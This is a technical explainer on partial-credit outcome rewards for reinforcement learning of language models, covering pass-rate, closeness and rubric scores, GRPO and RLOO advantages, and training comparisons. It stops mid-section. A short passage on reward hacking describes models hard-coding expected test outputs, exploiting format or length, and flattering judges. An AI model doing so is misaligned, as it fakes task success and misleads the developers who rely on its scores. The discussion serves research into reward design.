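# Partial-credit outcome rewards from graded answers, test pass rates and rubric items

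## All-or-nothing, graded and itemised scores for a finished answer

A partial-credit outcome reward is a score for a language model's finished answer that can fall anywhere between failure and full success. Developers use such scores in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make answers like its high-scoring ones more likely. The common alternative is all-or-nothing scoring, which gives 1 to a fully correct answer and 0 to everything else. A program that passes nine of its ten tests earns 0.9 with partial credit and 0 with all-or-nothing scoring.

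Both schemes are in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Graders*, a documentation page for developers who fine-tune the company's models, describes scoring procedures that return a number from 0 to 1, and advises that partial credit sometimes helps more than a bare 0 or 1. (OpenAI is now withdrawing the feature.)

### How a model learns from scored answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and first learns to do this by predicting the next token in a very large body of text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides later training into fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last is the newest, and it suits tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming problems with a set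 of tests.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as a loop. The model, which researchers call the *policy*, produces several responses to a prompt, and each response gets a single number as its reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with higher rewards more probable, and the loop repeats with the updated model. Responses are sampled, so the same prompt can produce different answers. One complete sampled attempt, including its reasoning, is called a *rollout*.

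Many current methods sample a *group* of rollouts for the same prompt and compare them with one another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced one of the most widely used of these methods, used groups of 64. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used groups of 16 in its programming experiments.

An *outcome reward* is a score given once, to the finished answer, while *process supervision* gives feedback on the intermediate steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) drew this distinction early on, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The partial-credit rewards discussed here are still outcome rewards, however finely they divide the scale.

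### Two meanings of "dense"

Researchers often describe partial-credit rewards as "dense" and all-or-nothing rewards as "sparse". Unfortunately they use the same pair of words for two different things.

Researchers call a reward denser either because it comes more often or because it takes more values. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the first meaning. It defines reward density as the number of positions in a response that receive a training signal, so a score after every step is denser than one score at the end. Li and colleagues use the second meaning when they call the fraction of passed tests dense. Each rollout still gets exactly one score, but many of those scores fall between 0 and 1.

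Some papers call a graded score for a finished answer a dense reward. Clay and colleagues use the term for both this kind of score and credit for intermediate results. For a task in which the model had to produce a fixed sentence, they scored the finished text once by its edit distance from the target, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the two. For a mathematics problem, they had a second language model read the reasoning and award credit for any of five intermediate results. *T1* (2026), a paper on training a model to carry out long tasks in a command-line terminal, also calls its reward dense, although the whole score arrives on the last token of the attempt.

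Scores differ in timing, meaning how often they are given, and in *resolution*, meaning how many distinct values they can take. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for written scoring criteria in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, treating the stage being assessed (final output or process) and the fineness of the criteria as independent dimensions. For example, a right-or-wrong verdict after each step is frequent but coarse, while a test pass rate at the end is infrequent but fine. Comparing partial credit with all-or-nothing scoring means keeping the timing fixed at one score per finished answer and varying the resolution.

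### Four ways to score an answer

Take a programming problem with m tests, and let s₁ be 1 if the program passes the first test and 0 if it fails, and so on up to sₘ. In the notation of Li and colleagues, slightly simplified, the *pass-rate reward* is the fraction of tests passed:

R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

The *binary reward* uses the same tests and keeps less of the result:

R = 1 if the program passes all m tests, and 0 otherwise

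A program that passes every test is a *full pass*. With ten tests, the pass-rate reward has eleven possible values and the binary reward has two. Outside programming, the binary reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches the known one.

*T1* divides the number of passed checks by 20 on every task, however many checks the task has. It does this because passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task and 2 of 4 on an easy one both give a pass rate of 0.5, though the first may take far more work. With the fixed denominator, they score 0.5 and 0.1. This only makes sense if a check represents roughly the same amount of work on every task. *T1* built its tasks with that aim, but describes the match as approximate.

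Where the answer is a number, a *closeness reward* can rise as the prediction nears the target. A standard form, which Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, use as a baseline, is negative squared error:

R = −(prediction − target)²

In their small example, the target is 5 and three rollouts predict 3, 4 and 8, so the rewards are −4, −1 and −9. An exact-match reward would give all three a zero. Because the error is squared, the prediction that is off by three gets nine times the penalty of the one that is off by one. Unlike a pass rate, this reward has no lower limit, and its size depends on the units of the target. Edit distance can grade text answers in a similar way.

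The fourth kind is for answers that no program can check, such as medical advice. A rubric, as Chen and colleagues define it, is a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out, each prompt has its own rubric of 7 to 20 items, and a *judge*, here another language model, decides for each item whether the answer meets it. Write c₁ for the first verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no) and w₁ for the weight of that criterion. The *rubric reward* is then a normalised weighted sum:

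R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Gunjal and colleagues weight criteria labelled essential at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. They phrase the pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so avoiding one adds to the score. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind. An answer that misses only the essential point scores 1.9 out of 2.9, about 0.66. An answer that makes the essential point and avoids the pitfall but misses the other two also scores 1.9, so the training algorithm receives the same number for two very different answers. The *aggregation*, the rule that turns separate verdicts into one number, therefore matters as much as the verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues also try an aggregation without fixed weights, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

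The four scores are closely related. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a binary reward is a rubric with one criterion. With m = 1, w₁ = 1, and c₁ defined as "the answer matches the known one" or "the program passes every test", the formula returns only 1 or 0. By the same formula, a pass-rate reward is a rubric with equal weights, in which each criterion is a test run by a computer. Using many criteria instead of one makes the score finer-grained, but it requires deciding how much each criterion should count.

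### From scores to updates

Whether a score is good depends on how the other attempts at the same problem scored, so the algorithm uses the *advantage*, which measures how much better a rollout scored than its group. A pass rate of 0.5 gives a positive advantage if the other attempts scored 0.1 and a negative one if they scored 0.9. Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

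GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method from *DeepSeekMath*, subtracts the group's mean score μ from the rollout's score r and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

A = (r − μ) / σ

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) leaves the rollout itself out of the average and does not divide:

A = r − (mean score of the other rollouts in the group)

*Back to Basics* (2024) applied RLOO to language models and credits the estimator to Kool and colleagues (2019). According to the paper, RLOO is appealing because it estimates the expected score for each rollout from the other rollouts on the same prompt, so there is no need to train a second network to predict it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes that the RLOO advantage is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many draws, while GRPO's is not.

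*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lays out RLOO and GRPO line by line, and the two procedures are identical through the scoring step. After that, GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy. In a group of N rollouts, RLOO's advantage equals (r − μ) multiplied by N/(N − 1), while GRPO's equals (r − μ) divided by the group's standard deviation, so both methods encourage the same rollouts and differ only in how strongly. GRPO's division enlarges small differences when the scores in a group lie close together, and it cancels any constant factor. All rollouts in a group attempt the same task, so under GRPO the fixed denominator of *T1* would give the same advantages as the plain pass rate. However, *T1* trains with PPO, an older method that uses a separate value network, and there the scale does matter.

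Suppose a policy writes four programs for a problem with ten tests, and the programs pass 0, 3, 5 and 9 tests, so none passes all ten.

| Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage from binary reward | Pass-rate reward | GRPO advantage from pass rate | RLOO advantage from pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.30 | −0.57 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.38 | −0.17 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
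| 9 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.63 |

For the pass rates, the mean is 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.327, which gives the GRPO column. Under binary scoring, all four programs have the same reward, so none differs from the mean and the policy learns nothing from them. This is a *zero-signal group*. GRPO's formula gives 0/0 here, and Shen and colleagues describe the usual fixes, which are to add a tiny constant to the denominator or skip the group. Both result in a zero update. The update is also zero when every rollout succeeds, so a binary reward provides no signal on problems that are much too hard or much too easy for the current policy. Partial credit looks most attractive on the hard problems, because a policy that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail on all 16 rollouts of a group about 85% of the time.

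Partial credit also changes the advantages in groups where binary scoring already provides a training signal. If the fourth program passes all ten tests, binary scoring gives it a GRPO advantage of 1.73 and gives each of the other three −0.58. Pass-rate scoring gives the four programs −1.24, −0.41, 0.14 and 1.51. Binary scoring therefore lowers the probability of the program that passes half the tests, while pass-rate scoring raises it slightly, even though the group contains a correct program. Whether that increase is useful depends on whether a half-passing program is a step towards a correct one, which cannot be determined from the score alone.

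In all these cases, GRPO and RLOO give every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether it belongs to a decisive step or a wasted detour. A finer outcome reward can change the value of that advantage, but every token still shares it. With the process supervision in *DeepSeekMath*, a model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. If three steps have normalised scores of 0.8, 0.5 and −1.5, their tokens get advantages of −0.2, −1.0 and −1.5, so the later steps are penalised more heavily.

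### Measuring success

To find out which reward trained the better programmer, researchers need a yardstick that does not depend on the reward. The usual one for code is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is a full pass. Li and colleagues use the standard estimate: sample n programs for a problem, count the c that pass every test, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

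where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn from the n are all failures. With 16 samples and 2 full passes, pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@4 is 0.45. (Raising the failure rate to the fourth power gives 0.41 instead, and that shortcut underestimates systematically.) A high pass@1 means the policy is reliable. Pass@k at larger k is closer to a measure of which problems the policy can solve at all, given several tries. Pass@k is itself all-or-nothing, and a program that passes nine tests of ten counts as a failure whichever reward the policy trained on.

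The tests and criteria that produce a reward only approximate what the developers want. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. For example, a program might return the expected outputs for the known test inputs without computing anything. According to Shen and colleagues, models can typically exploit fixed rules through format, length or test cases, and can mislead a judge with long-winded or flattering answers. All four rewards can in principle be hacked, but the partial ones also give credit for tricks that only partly work.

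The choice between a coarse and a fine final score matters for learning, exploitation and reasoning. Partial credit provides a learning signal where a binary reward provides none, but the policy may only learn to write more programs that pass most of the tests, rather than more that pass all of them. Rewarding parts of a solution may also make the score easier to game than rewarding only a complete one.

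Every outcome reward, coarse or fine, scores the answer and not the steps that led to it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) notes that checking only final answers also credits solutions that reach the right result by wrong reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found that, on school mathematics, outcome-based training matched process-based training on final-answer errors with less labelling, but that correct steps required either feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. Could a finer score for the answer influence the reasoning at all, or does that require a different signal?

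## What theory predicts when the final score is made finer

The case for partial credit rests on the groups from which a binary reward teaches nothing. Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability p and makes N independent attempts. All of them succeed with probability p^N and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of a zero-signal group is

p^N + (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.01 and N = 16, the second term, 0.99^16, gives the 85% mentioned earlier. Larger groups lower this probability slowly, to 53% with 64 rollouts and below 10% only with 230. A policy that succeeds half the time produces a unanimous group of 16 about once in 33,000 groups.

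Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that using an average success rate understates the share of zero-signal groups. The formula is convex in p, so a mixture of easy and hard problems produces more zero-signal groups than equally difficult problems with the same average. For a success rate of 0.25 and groups of four, the formula gives 32%. In one training run on grade-school mathematics, they logged 800 groups of four and found that 69% were zero-signal. Every answer was wrong in 55% of the groups and right in about 14%.

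Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes how this gets worse during training. As the policy improves, it always solves more of the problems but still never solves the hardest, and the band in between narrows from both sides. Partial credit slows this narrowing, but some groups still get identical scores. For example, sixteen programs that all crash on startup all have a pass rate of zero. Verma's first serious run scored exactly 0.000 for 156 steps on a task far beyond the model, and a finer score would have helped only if some attempts had earned partial credit.

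### What a binary reward does with a rare success

Once a group contains both successes and failures, a binary reward gives a strong signal. Let p now stand for the share of successes in the group, which is also the mean score. Every score is 0 or 1 and so equals its own square, which means that the average of the squares is p as well. The variance is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p), and GRPO's formula gives

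success: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

failure: (0 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive these expressions and show that, with a binary reward, GRPO widens the gap between the probabilities of correct and incorrect rollouts. For a group of 16 the values are:

| Successes | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Average size of advantage |
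|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.48 |

A lone success gets almost four times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group. But the average size of the advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), which peaks when half the attempts succeed. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* that the whole update is also largest there, assuming that all successes push the model in roughly one direction and all failures in another.

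*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same update in a different way. It treats the update on a problem as a pull towards the kinds of reasoning that produce correct answers, and finds that GRPO multiplies this pull by √(p/(1 − p)), where p is again the success probability. This weight keeps rising with p, so by this measure GRPO favours easy problems. But the pull itself fades as p approaches 1, because nearly all of the policy's reasoning already leads to correct answers. On hard problems both analyses imply a small average update, since the weight is only about 0.1 at p = 0.01.

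### Remedies that keep the binary score

Partial credit is one of several ways to deal with zero-signal groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three algorithms by how they treat a group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") leaves out the division, and DAPO drops the groups in which it is zero. Dropping a group creates no new signal, but it makes room in the training batch for groups that have one, which requires extra sampling.

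Kim and colleagues' method, Pilot-Commit, reduces the number of rollouts needed. It makes a few trial attempts at each problem and uses the remaining rollouts only on problems with mixed results. With 64 or 128 rollouts per problem, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy. With 16 rollouts per problem, it needed only 1.0 to 1.4 times as many. The method also postpones the problems for which partial credit looks most useful. In the 16-rollout version, a problem stays in the batch if at least one of eight trial attempts succeeds, which happens about 8% of the time at p = 0.01.

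Nie and colleagues instead replace the group mean with a fixed reference. They set the advantage to A = 2r − 1, so a correct answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. When every attempt fails, training makes all of them less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other answers. They prove that, on average, this raises the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds. With groups of four, the fixed reference reached 73.8% accuracy on the mathematics test, against 28.4% for normalised group-mean advantages and 25.5% before training. With groups of eight, the fixed reference reached 85.8% and the group-mean method 81.7%, so larger groups removed most of the group-mean method's shortfall.

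Theory only partly explains the result with groups of four. Subtracting a constant from every score does not change the average update, and Nie and colleagues calculate that the expected update at p = 0.25 is only 1.4 times larger with the fixed reference. They attribute the difference to learning from the all-wrong groups. Those groups still contain no information about which wrong answer came closest. Among these remedies, only partial credit provides that information, and its value depends on whether its measure of closeness is useful.

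### Small differences at full strength

Suppose four answers score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087, so the GRPO advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give the same advantages. GRPO's formula preserves only the relative sizes of the differences between scores, so multiplying every score in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the update unchanged. RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, gives the best answer an advantage of 0.02 in the first group and 1 in the second.

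A binary score limits how far this rescaling can go. In a group of eight with mixed results, the standard deviation is at least 0.33 (one success or one failure) and at most 0.5 (four of each), so dividing by it changes the relative scale of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound for 0/1 rewards. Fractional rewards have no comparable limit. In the paper's example, a model recommends films, and a title's score is the share of human respondents who named it. If one generated list contains a title that a single respondent out of 40 named, and the other lists contain nothing that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the title. This forty-fold amplification is a worst case. One run with such fractional scores diverged after about 850 steps, but with an added control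 on the length of the lists, a different model trained normally and did about as well as with 0/1 scores.

Rescaling also undermines the obvious precaution of giving partial credit only a small weight. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows why. If every attempt fails, the scores take the form C + λs, where C is the shared task reward, s is the bonus and λ is its weight. The mean is C + λs̄ and the standard deviation is λσₛ, so the advantage is

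A = (C + λs − C − λs̄) / (λσₛ) = (s − s̄) / σₛ

and λ cancels. The result holds as long as the bonus accounts for most of the variation in the group and that variation is well above the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator.

Wang tested this with agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Agents earned 10 points for completing a task and a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Training collapsed with λ at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and in each case the agents ended up completing no more than 1% of their tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of training without the bonus. The experiment used a bonus at every step, so it does not directly test partial credit for final answers, but the cancellation applies to any score.

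For example, suppose a developer gives 1 for a full pass and a tenth of the pass rate otherwise. The four programs from the earlier table, which pass 0, 3, 5 and 9 of ten tests, then score 0, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09. Their GRPO advantages are the same as with plain pass rates. If the fourth program passes all ten tests, the scores are 0, 0.03, 0.05 and 1, and the advantages are −0.64, −0.57, −0.52 and 1.73, close to those from a binary reward. The discount therefore has an effect only when the group contains a full pass.

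*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus random error, and points out that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards magnifies the error when the answers are nearly equal in quality. In its experiments, removing the division improved results for fine but noisy rewards and made little difference for sparse, noise-free ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) similarly derives a lower bound on the error of the update. The bound quadruples if the reward variance on a problem falls to a quarter and nothing else changes.

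Random errors cancel out over many groups because they favour no particular kind of answer, but a consistent bias does not. If a judge gives longer answers an extra 0.02, that bias can determine the whole update whenever the answers are otherwise tied. Test results are usually repeatable, so they have less random error, but a difference of one trivial test still has its full effect on the update.

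GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards may cause both the danger of partial credit and its benefit on hard problems. Li and colleagues compared pass-rate and binary rewards for programming, and found that pass rates sped up early learning under GRPO but did so much less under RLOO. They suggest that GRPO's division amplified the advantages of partly correct programs while full passes were scarce. Leaving out the division makes partial credit safer, but it also removes some of this amplification on the problems where a binary reward fails.

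### When the two rewards have different goals

Beyond individual updates, the two rewards can be compared by the policy each favours in the long run. Training on the binary reward maximises the probability of a full pass, while training on the pass-rate reward maximises the expected fraction of tests passed. A policy that always passes every test gets the top score on both, and no other policy gets the top score on either, since an average pass rate of 1 requires every program to pass every test. If training can reach such a policy, the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

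When full success is unreliable, rewarding the fraction of tests passed can favor a different policy than rewarding only full success. For example, policy A always writes a program that passes nine of ten tests, while policy B passes all ten half the time and four the rest of the time. Policy A has the higher average pass rate, 90% versus 70%, but only policy B ever passes every test.

| | Expected pass rate | Probability of a full pass |
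|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.5 |

A gets a higher pass-rate reward than B but a lower binary reward. B is clearly better for someone who needs a working program, because four attempts with B include a full pass 94% of the time, while A never produces one. A might still be preferable where a program that handles most inputs is useful.

Adding tests makes the score finer but weakens the guarantee that a high average pass rate gives about full passes. An incomplete program passes at most m − 1 of m tests, so a policy with average pass rate R must produce full passes with probability at least 1 − m(1 − R). With ten tests, an average of 0.9 does not guarantee any full passes, as policy A shows, and guaranteeing them half the time requires an average of 0.95. With 100 tests, the same guarantee requires an average of 0.995.

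A developer could discount incomplete programs by multiplying their pass rates by some number c below 1. Policy A then scores 0.9c and policy B scores 0.5 + 0.2c, so B scores higher when c is below about 0.71. But GRPO partly undoes this correction. A policy close to A, whose programs pass eight or nine tests, produces groups without a full pass. The discount cancels in those groups, so training pushes towards passing nine tests as strongly as it would without the discount.

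Other partial scores also change what the model is trained to maximize. When a model is uncertain of an answer, the guess with the highest expected reward depends on how the reward measures closeness. Rubric rewards let strong performance on one criterion offset a failure on another.

### Why the shaping guarantee does not apply

Reinforcement learning has a well-known method for adding intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) assign each state of a task a number called its potential, Φ. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

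γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the rate at which later rewards lose value. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far, and γ is usually 1. This is *potential-based shaping*. Over a whole attempt the intermediate potentials cancel in pairs, and the total bonus is Φ(end) − Φ(start). All attempts at a problem start from the same prompt, and the method gives every finished attempt the same potential, normally zero. Each attempt therefore earns the same total bonus whatever it contains, and the ranking of policies stays as it was.

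A pass-rate bonus breaks the condition on finished attempts. Written as a potential, it would have to end at 0.9 for a program that passes nine tests and 0.3 for one that passes three. The totals would then differ between attempts, so the guarantee would no longer hold. A developer cannot repair the bonus and still use it to rank final answers, because any bonus on a finished answer that satisfies the condition must be the same for every answer to the problem. GRPO and RLOO would subtract such a bonus along with the group's average. Potential-based shaping can still move credit to earlier steps.

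The theorem does not cover Wang's prediction bonus, though the bonus can easily look safe because it has the form of a difference between successive potentials. The theorem requires a fixed potential, and this one measures the accuracy of the policy's own predictions, so it changes as the policy changes. The bonus's form also keeps its total over an attempt from exceeding λ, but that limit did not protect against GRPO, which rescaled the bonus.

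A reward that falls outside the guarantee may still be harmless. The pass-rate reward, for example, has the right optimum when perfect performance is achievable. The theorem guarantees nothing in the other cases, which include policies like A and B.

### A bonus for the right format

Many developers give a small reward for putting the answer in the required form, even if it is wrong. This is partial credit with three levels, and Zhou and colleagues work out its effect exactly. A correct answer earns α, a wrong answer in the right format earns β, and anything else earns γ (here a score, not the discount rate above). The update on a problem then splits into two pulls:

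(α − β) × P(correct) × pull towards reasoning that leads to correct answers

\+ (β − γ) × P(format) × pull towards reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.1, and any other answer scores 0. If a policy uses the right format half the time, format has a weight of 0.05. Correctness has a weight of 0.45 on a problem the policy solves half the time, but only 0.009 on a problem it solves once in a hundred tries. On the harder problem, format therefore has more than five times the weight of correctness. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policy will tend to exploit the format bonus on hard problems where the format is easy.

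The danger should shrink as the policy learns the format. Once nearly every answer is well formatted, the pull towards formatted answers can change little, even though its weight is at its highest. A format bonus can therefore be a reasonable way to get training started. Partial reward is more worrying when it is for something the policy can keep increasing, such as length or the number of easy criteria met.

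Only the gaps between score levels affect the update, so making the score for a formatted wrong answer negative does not solve the problem by itself. Scores of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.5 produce the same update as 1, 0.1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues propose dividing each part of the reward by how often the policy earns it. In the example, this fixes the weights at 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format, however hard the question is. The correction still works only if the policy gets some answers right.

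The same algebra applies to a pass rate. The update has one term for each test, and the tests that the policy already passes frequently get the most weight. A suite with many easy tests can therefore skew the update the way a format bonus does.

### Do finer rewards converge faster?

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that training converges faster with finer rewards. The task is unlearning, in which training makes a model stop producing information about a chosen person. The binary reward is 1 if an answer contains no forbidden term. A second reward falls exponentially with the number of forbidden terms, and a third also weights each term by its importance. Under the theorem, training converges slowest with the binary reward and fastest with the weighted one.

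Zaradoukas and colleagues assume in their proof sketch that the speed of learning depends on the average size of the advantage. For the binary reward, they take this size to be proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is correct under GRPO because it accounts for the division by the spread of the scores. For the two graded rewards, they omit that division and take the size to be proportional to the spread of the underlying counts or penalties. But their own definition of the advantage includes the division, so a wider spread does not by itself give larger advantages.

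The general ranking fails when the division is applied throughout. The average size of a GRPO advantage cannot exceed 1, whatever the score, and a binary reward reaches that limit when half the attempts succeed, so no finer reward can produce larger advantages there. A graded reward does produce larger updates when most binary groups are unanimous, because almost any variation in scores gives a larger update than none. Even then, a larger update speeds up learning only if it points in a useful direction, and on a hard problem with a format bonus it may mostly train the model to follow the format.

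The experiments fit this narrower claim better than they fit the theorem. After 1,500 steps, the exponential reward had removed slightly less of the target knowledge than the binary reward on all three main measures. On fill-in-the-blank questions, for example, where lower is better, the exponential reward scored 0.379 and the binary reward 0.372. The best weighted reward scored 0.346, and by step 500 it matched the binary reward's overall level at step 1,500. But other ways of setting the weights gave 0.372 and 0.397 on the same questions, so the choice of weights mattered more than having a graded score. These differences are also small compared with the variation between the 20 people whose information the model had to forget.

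### Whether partial success leads to full success

The remaining question is whether making partly correct answers more likely also makes fully correct ones more likely. Let F be the probability of a full pass and R the expected pass rate, both as functions of the model's parameters. A small training step of size η in the direction that raises R fastest changes F by approximately

η × (∇F · ∇R)

where ∇F and ∇R are the directions of steepest increase, and the dot product is positive if they broadly agree. Partial credit helps with full success when the product is positive and hurts when it is negative.

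The definition of the reward does not determine that sign. Suppose two programs each pass nine of ten tests and so earn 0.9. One uses the right algorithm but mishandles an empty list. The other tries every possibility and runs out of time on the one large input. Making the first more likely probably helps, because a correct program would share most of its text. Making the second more likely may strengthen an approach that can never pass the last test. A policy may write either kind. Which kind is more common, and how far training on either carries over to correct programs, depend on the model and the tests, so only experiments can determine the sign.

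## Training runs comparing test pass rate with all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers used graded test rewards for some years before comparing them carefully with binary ones. CodeRL (2022), an early system for training code models by reinforcement learning, based its reward on what happened when a program ran. In 2025 several projects used finer scores as part of larger designs. PRIME, mainly a method for scoring intermediate steps, used the plain pass rate as its outcome reward for code. Xiaomi sorted tests by difficulty and gave partial credit accordingly when training its language model MiMo. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for the number of trusted tests its programs passed, while also training it to write tests.

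This history gives little evidence about whether the finer score helped. According to Li and colleagues, the PRIME paper does not examine the pass rate in isolation, and the MiMo paper evaluates its weighted tests only briefly. A good result for a whole system could come from any of its parts. To find out what the reward contributes, researchers have to train the same model twice and change only the reward.

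### The same training with two rewards

Li and colleagues compared the two rewards by training three open models of 4 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on 3,521 contest-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset and tested on 403 newer ones. Each run made 768 updates. For each update, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, or nearly 800,000 programs per run. The learning rate and other settings were the same for both rewards.

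The table gives average scores on the test problems, in percent.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

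Models trained with the two rewards have nearly equal pass@1 scores, except for Qwen3-4B, which scores 2.2 points higher with the binary reward. On pass@16, the binary reward gives higher scores in all four pairs, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. If partial credit helped models learn to solve hard problems, one would expect it to give the higher pass@16 scores, because pass@16 counts a problem as solved when a single attempt succeeds.

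The deficit on pass@16 is small, though. For the DeepSeek model with GRPO, Li and colleagues also list which test problems each run solved at least once. Only 23 problems were solved by just one of the two runs, 15 by the binary run and 8 by the pass-rate run. Tossing a coin for each of the 23 would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from pass rates in this setting, but much weaker evidence that they do harm.

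The early lead that pass rates gave the DeepSeek model under GRPO shrank as training went on, though a developer limited to a short run might still prefer them. The two finished policies had the same outcome on 97% of the training problems. Both solved 2,650 and both failed on 774, while only one policy solved each of the other 97. The 774 matter for the theoretical argument because a binary reward gives little or no signal on such problems, yet the pass-rate reward did not lead the model to solve them either.

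Li and colleagues then tried to improve the pass-rate reward for the DeepSeek model under GRPO. In one variant, modelled on MiMo's reward, passing harder tests earned more. They sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard by how often programs from three models, including the DeepSeek model, passed them. The model trained with this variant scored 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, both slightly below its scores with the binary reward. MiMo's developers did not publish all the details of their reward, so the variant may not match it.

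The other variant used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as training with the binary reward throughout. The switch seems to have removed the small loss on pass@16 without improving on binary training.

Li and colleagues attribute these results to the direction of the updates, because in their probes, updates from groups of partly correct programs barely raised the probability of a correct one.

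### The same comparison at a larger scale

Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) at the French company Mistral found much the same with a larger model. In *Magistral*, they trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with each reward. Their system discards groups whose scores are too similar to be useful for training. With pass rates, it discarded a third as much data as with all-or-nothing scoring, which made training faster, but the final score on LiveCodeBench was 2% lower.

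Comparing the runs by training steps favours the binary reward, because discarded groups used computing time and the binary run had more of them. With equal computing time, the pass-rate run could have trained for more steps and might have closed a gap of 2%. Rastogi and colleagues nevertheless list the pass-rate reward among the approaches that did not work, and suggest that it may give a false signal in favour of incorrect programs.

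GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation does not seem to explain the disappointing results. Rastogi and colleagues normalised advantages over a minibatch of many problems, and RLOO omits the division. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also omitted it in *Beyond Binary*, and a raw pass-rate reward still scored below the binary reward on three of their five benchmarks.

### When the policy never writes a correct program

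All these models could solve a good share of their problems before training or soon after it began. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked at models that could at first solve few or none. They built DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems grouped into families by the kind of solution they call for.

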